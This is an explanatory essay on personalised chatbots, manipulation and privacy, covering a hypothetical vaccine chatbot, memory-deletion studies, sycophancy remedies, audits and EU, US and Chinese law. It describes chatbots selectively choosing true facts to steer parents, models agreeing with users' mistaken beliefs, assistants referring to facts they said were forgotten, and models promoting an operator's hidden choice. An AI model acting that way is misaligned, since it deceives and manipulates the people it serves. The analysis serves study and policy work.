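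The two schemes can give different results. Kirk and colleagues would allow one company's model to adopt far-left or far-right values while another's stayed near the centre, whereas Gârbacea would require safeguards from both. Kirk and colleagues' scheme is weakest in the case of the loan seller on commission because, unless the law restricts it, an operator that profits from steering its users also sets the limits on steering. In 2023 they acknowledged that they were assuming companies would act in good faith or face regulation. They also acknowledged that anyone with enough skill could run an open model outside the scheme. They left open which principles should decide what belongs at each level, a gap that Gârbacea's list could partly fill.

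### A worried parent asks about a vaccine

Suppose a mother asks a chatbot whether her one-year-old should have the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The chatbot has a record that she is a nurse, distrusts drug companies and has a friend whose child once had a seizure after a vaccination.

It can use clinical terms and begin with seizures, because those are what worry her. It can say that her worry is understandable after what she saw. It can also cite publicly funded research instead of the manufacturer's, if both support the same conclusion. These changes help her understand the answer without hiding anything from her.

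The vaccine causes a fever-related seizure in roughly one child in 3,000 to 4,000, and these seizures rarely do lasting harm. Measles kills about one to three of every 1,000 children who catch it. Suppose the chatbot chooses which of these facts to tell each parent, much as Titova's politician did with his voters. It predicts that the mother will refuse the vaccine if it mentions seizures, so it tells her only about the deaths. It tells a father who dislikes vaccines only about the seizures, because he rates such answers highly. Every sentence in both answers is true, so a fact-checker would pass them, but the parents get opposite impressions of the risk.

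Gârbacea would let a model adapt its emphasis, and this example shows how far that can go. Selecting facts becomes steering when the model uses someone's profile to decide whether to tell them a fact that could reasonably change their decision. The model can fit the order, examples and vocabulary to each parent's profile, but it should tell every parent about both the seizures and the deaths.

The same applies to how a chatbot presents numbers. "About three children in 10,000 have a seizure" and "99.97% of children don't" describe the same risk. A chatbot that picks the version it expects to persuade this particular mother has begun to steer her, even if it gives her all the facts.

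Steering her towards the vaccine might well protect her child. It would still be manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account if the chatbot hid what it was doing, as with the secretly arranged articles about calories. If she later read about the seizures elsewhere, she would have good reason to doubt everything else the chatbot had told her.

In Google DeepMind's summary of its manipulation research, King contrasts a model that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to pressure them into a harmful choice. The selective chatbot fits neither description, because it uses only facts but chooses which ones to give, and it doesn't need to frighten anyone.

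A rule that keeps facts the same for everyone also has to let the text vary. The MMR vaccine contains weakened live viruses, so doctors avoid giving it to children with severely weakened immune systems. If the profile shows that the child is having chemotherapy, a standard recommendation to vaccinate would be dangerous. The advice should depend on the child's illness but not on the mother's distrust of drug companies.

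Current models may be least reliable with the parents who most need correcting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without giving them a user profile. The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from people who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from people who seemed open to it.

### What people want a model to forget

Gârbacea wants users to be able to view, correct and delete what a model has learned about them. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked 146 American users to describe things they had told a chatbot and later wanted it to forget. Participants described 179 incidents, which fell into 15 categories. Some of these, such as moments of emotional vulnerability and activities that carry a stigma, go beyond the usual legal lists of sensitive data. The researchers recruited only people who had wanted a chatbot to forget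 something, so the survey can't show how common that wish is.

People can hold such wishes and still tell chatbots intimate things unprompted. In one experiment, nearly everyone disclosed personal information to a chatbot that asked in the right way. Xu and colleagues point out that people may share a detail because the chatbot needs it to help them. Someone who describes a panic attack to get immediate advice hasn't agreed to a permanent note about it. Many users also don't know what the system has kept, so their continued use is weak evidence that they don't mind.

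People's wishes and behaviour conflict more clearly over flattery. Gârbacea argues that many people don't want to end up in a filter bubble, where they hear only what they already believe, and that a model could learn this wish along with their other preferences. The review by Ghosh and colleagues cites research in which people trusted and preferred chatbots that agreed with them too much. A model that learns only from ratings will learn to agree with people even if they want to be challenged. Developers would have to ask users about that wish directly and give it priority over the ratings.

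People can turn memory off, delete individual items or open a temporary chat, but they must choose a temporary chat before they start talking. Xu and colleagues built FENCE, a tool that applies standing rules. A user selects categories in advance, and when a conversation touches one of them, the chatbot can use the information during that conversation but saves nothing from it unless the user makes an exception. Fifteen people tried both FENCE and ordinary deletion, and described FENCE as easier to use and more trustworthy. All of them had previously wanted a chatbot to forget something, so they were a receptive audience, and users can feel in control without being protected from exploitation.

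### Whether deletion works

Deleting a note doesn't always delete the information. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three products. ChatGPT mentioned a fact again after a user had asked it to forget that fact. Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and said it wouldn't retain it, but later referred to the fact because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, a user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the model's remaining replies revealed where the user lived.

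The Paris example shows why searching for a word and deleting every match isn't enough. A chatbot reads earlier messages before it writes a reply, and any of them may influence what it writes. Ohrimenko therefore defines deletion as removing a message, every reply the model wrote with that message in its context, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in its context, and so on.

If a chatbot processes the whole conversation for each reply, deleting the first message means deleting every reply after it. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, avoids this by giving the model only the most relevant earlier messages and recording which ones it received. In her experiments, DeLLM achieved a high deletion rate while the model remained useful.

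*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) describes a user with three bicycles who buys a fourth, then asks the assistant to forget the purchase but keep everything else, including a tourist board's contact details. The assistant's congratulations must be forgotten too, because they repeat the new total. A test should check both that the assistant has forgotten the fourth bicycle and that it can still provide the board's phone number. The paper's system stores memories in separate rows so that it can exclude particular ones, although an attacker could still detect that some records had once existed.

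A reliable way to delete stored details would have helped the indebted borrower if she had regretted mentioning her parents, but it wouldn't help someone who never learns that a detail is being used against them.

### Sharing less in the first place

Data minimisation, or collecting only what a task requires, would limit what a hacker, a new owner or an unscrupulous operator could exploit. Dash and colleagues built a tool for this, Attribution Shield, as part of their study of ChatGPT's memory. It warns users when a question may reveal something sensitive and suggests a less personal version. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting.

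The researchers tested two versions of the tool on about 36 questions that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. Between 94% and 100% of the rewritten questions revealed less about the user, depending on the version and on whether GPT-4o or two of the researchers judged them. The researchers found that 87% of one version's rewrites and 91% of the other's still got a useful answer.

These results are promising, but the sample is small, and the test compared only the wording of the questions without checking whether ChatGPT would have saved fewer memories. Rewriting also removes details that sometimes matter. In one example, a woman describes her symptoms and a blood test, and one version of the tool reduces this to a question about whether the user could have diabetes. The mother with the vaccine question would be worse off if a privacy tool deleted the mention of her child's chemotherapy.

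### Making memory less flattering

Researchers have tested remedies for sycophancy more thoroughly than most other safeguards. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, stored them in commercial memory systems and then asked a model related questions. They measured how often the model adopted the user's mistake on questions it had answered correctly without any conversation history.

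On moral questions with a widely agreed answer, models switched 6.1% of the time when they could read the full conversation, but 41.0% of the time when they saw only notes made by a memory system called Mem0. The notes tended to record what the user believed and leave out the assistant's correction. Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies:

| What the model received | Switched on moral questions | Switched on science and medicine | Correct on a separate memory test |
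|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Mem0 notes | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| The notes with a warning that they may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Notes that also drew on the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| A summary of both sides of the conversation | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The best remedy removed more than two thirds of the switching on moral questions without making the model worse at remembering. This is good evidence that a developer can reduce sycophancy without giving up memory, although the model still switched about twice as often as it did with the full conversation.

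The researchers tested these remedies only on Mem0 and don't recommend deploying them as they stand. Notes that drew on the assistant's replies often attributed its corrections to the user, and there was no way to update the summaries as a user's history grew. Memory can also help. When the user's stored belief was right and the model had initially been wrong, memory led the model to the right answer in 72% to 87% of the moral cases.

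Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, withholding profiles or summarising them differently when a user needs correcting. The system would have to recognise such cases in advance, but a parent's question about vaccine risks may look the same whether or not she holds a false belief.

They tested the effect of the grading rules that developers use in training. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to reward agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and used them to train a small model with an AI judge. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the judge favoured these values, 36.9% when it favoured their opposites and 37.9% when it was neutral. Better grading rules would therefore help a little, for aggregated models as well as personalised ones.

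### Sponsors, other views and audits

A ban on using profiles for sponsored content would stop an operator from choosing the borrower's loan offer based on her guilt or her bank balance, but it would do less about sponsorship. The chatbot in the e-book experiment steered most shoppers to sponsored books without any stored profiles. Banning paid promotion from chatbot advice altogether would address that result more directly, and would also protect users of aggregated models.

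Another proposal is to make models show people views they don't share. Gârbacea would have a model satisfy a user's preferences as far as possible while meeting a minimum standard of diversity. Ghosh and colleagues propose side-by-side personas, which would serve the same purpose. Most research on such systems relies on automated scores or expert ratings instead of tests with real users. The closest evidence, which is encouraging but indirect, comes from Stray and colleagues, who found that answers with a paragraph for each side lost little approval.

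Giving both sides equal space suits some questions better than others. A parent who asks whether vaccination should be compulsory benefits from hearing the best arguments on each side, because the question is about values. Equal space would mislead her if she asked whether the MMR vaccine causes more serious harm than measles, which is a factual question.

An audit can check whether a model keeps to any of these limits. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* offers a method. For its test of narrowed options, it gave a model 50 different user profiles, asked the same 100 requests for advice with each, and collected 20 answers to every combination. It then pooled all the suggestions, marked which ones would be useful to each person, and counted how often the model left those out. For any trait, such as a low income, the key figure is

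exclusion gap = share of useful suggestions missing for people with the trait − share missing for everyone else.

Suppose a model is answering people who could use free debt advice, and it fails to mention that advice in 60% of its answers to poor people and 35% of its answers to the others. No single answer would look suspicious, but the gap is 25 percentage points. For the vaccine question, an auditor could list the facts every parent needs and check whether the model tells any kind of parent fewer of them.

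If a model mistreats only the 2% of users with a particular weakness, an audit using 50 randomly chosen user profiles has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Auditors should therefore deliberately include people with debts, addictions and recent bereavements. They also need the operator's hidden instructions, since a model that treats everyone fairly in a laboratory may behave differently when its operator tells it to sell something.

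### What developers promise

Google DeepMind has added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities it tracks. The threshold, which King describes as exploratory, concerns models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. One borrower's bad loan would fall far below it. It is unknown whether adding memory would bring a model closer to the threshold.

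In April 2025, OpenAI instead removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its own framework and said it would handle it through its usage rules and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The February 2025 Model Spec forbids models from steering users in pursuit of agendas of their own, and it counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. This is close to the standard the vaccine case requires, although an operator's agenda can do as much damage as a model's.

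A promise about how a model will behave is useful only if the model behaves that way. In the airline tests, one OpenAI model almost never promoted the operator's hidden choice, but most of the other models promoted it.

### What the law forbids

The most direct rule is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers a technique only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Companies face fines of up to €35 million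 or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Both bans cover effects as well as aims, so an operator can break the law unintentionally. This helps with a case that is difficult for the philosophical accounts, in which training produces a manipulative method that nobody intended.

The harm threshold is a bigger obstacle. The indebted borrower has a fairly strong case, because her debts may count as an economic situation and a loan she can't afford could do her serious financial harm. The airline customer who accepts a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund loses $270, which few courts would call significant for most people. If a million customers did the same, together they would lose $270 million. The first ban mentions harm to groups, but the Act contains no method for adding up many small losses.

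Other European laws limit how advertisers can use profiles. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from targeting adverts by profiling people on sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions, and from showing profile-based adverts to users they know to be minors. Debt doesn't count as sensitive data. The Act also defines online platforms as services that spread users' content to the public, so it doesn't clearly cover a private conversation with a chatbot. The GDPR partly fills this gap by letting anyone object to profiling for direct marketing, after which the company must stop.

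The rules for political adverts are stricter. Since October 2025, campaigns in the EU may target people online only with personal data they collected from those people, and only if those people gave separate, explicit consent to its use for political advertising. For these adverts, profiling based on sensitive data is illegal even with consent. The rules would cover a campaign that used chatbot profiles to find persuadable voters, but not a chatbot whose ordinary answers lean towards one party because of its training.

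American states have passed narrower laws. Utah forbids companies that offer mental-health chatbots from choosing or customising adverts for other products based on what users tell the chatbot. This is the closest existing law to a ban on profile-based sponsorship. Texas prohibits AI systems that intentionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime. California requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind children regularly to take a break. None of these laws would clearly protect the borrower if she asked a general-purpose chatbot about a loan.

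China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also cover systems that generate content. They require companies to let users switch off personalisation or delete the labels assigned to them, and they forbid algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. Unlike Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the ban on encouraging overspending does not explicitly require significant harm.

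### Do any rules address sameness?

None of these laws limits how similar a shared model may make its users. Article 5 could apply to an aggregated model that manipulated a large group, but a bland default that raters liked involves no manipulative technique.

Some of the rules may increase homogenisation. A Chinese user who switches off personalisation gets the same version as everyone else. The Digital Services Act similarly requires the largest platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. China's 2023 rules for generative AI go further by requiring generated content to uphold "core socialist values", which deliberately narrows the range of acceptable answers.

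Another part of the Digital Services Act comes closest to imposing a duty to limit sameness. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to public debate and media pluralism. A regulator could argue that a chatbot's search service creates such a risk if it gives most of a country the same account of a contested question. But the duty would apply only if the service counted as a very large search engine, and the Act doesn't define how much variety would be enough.
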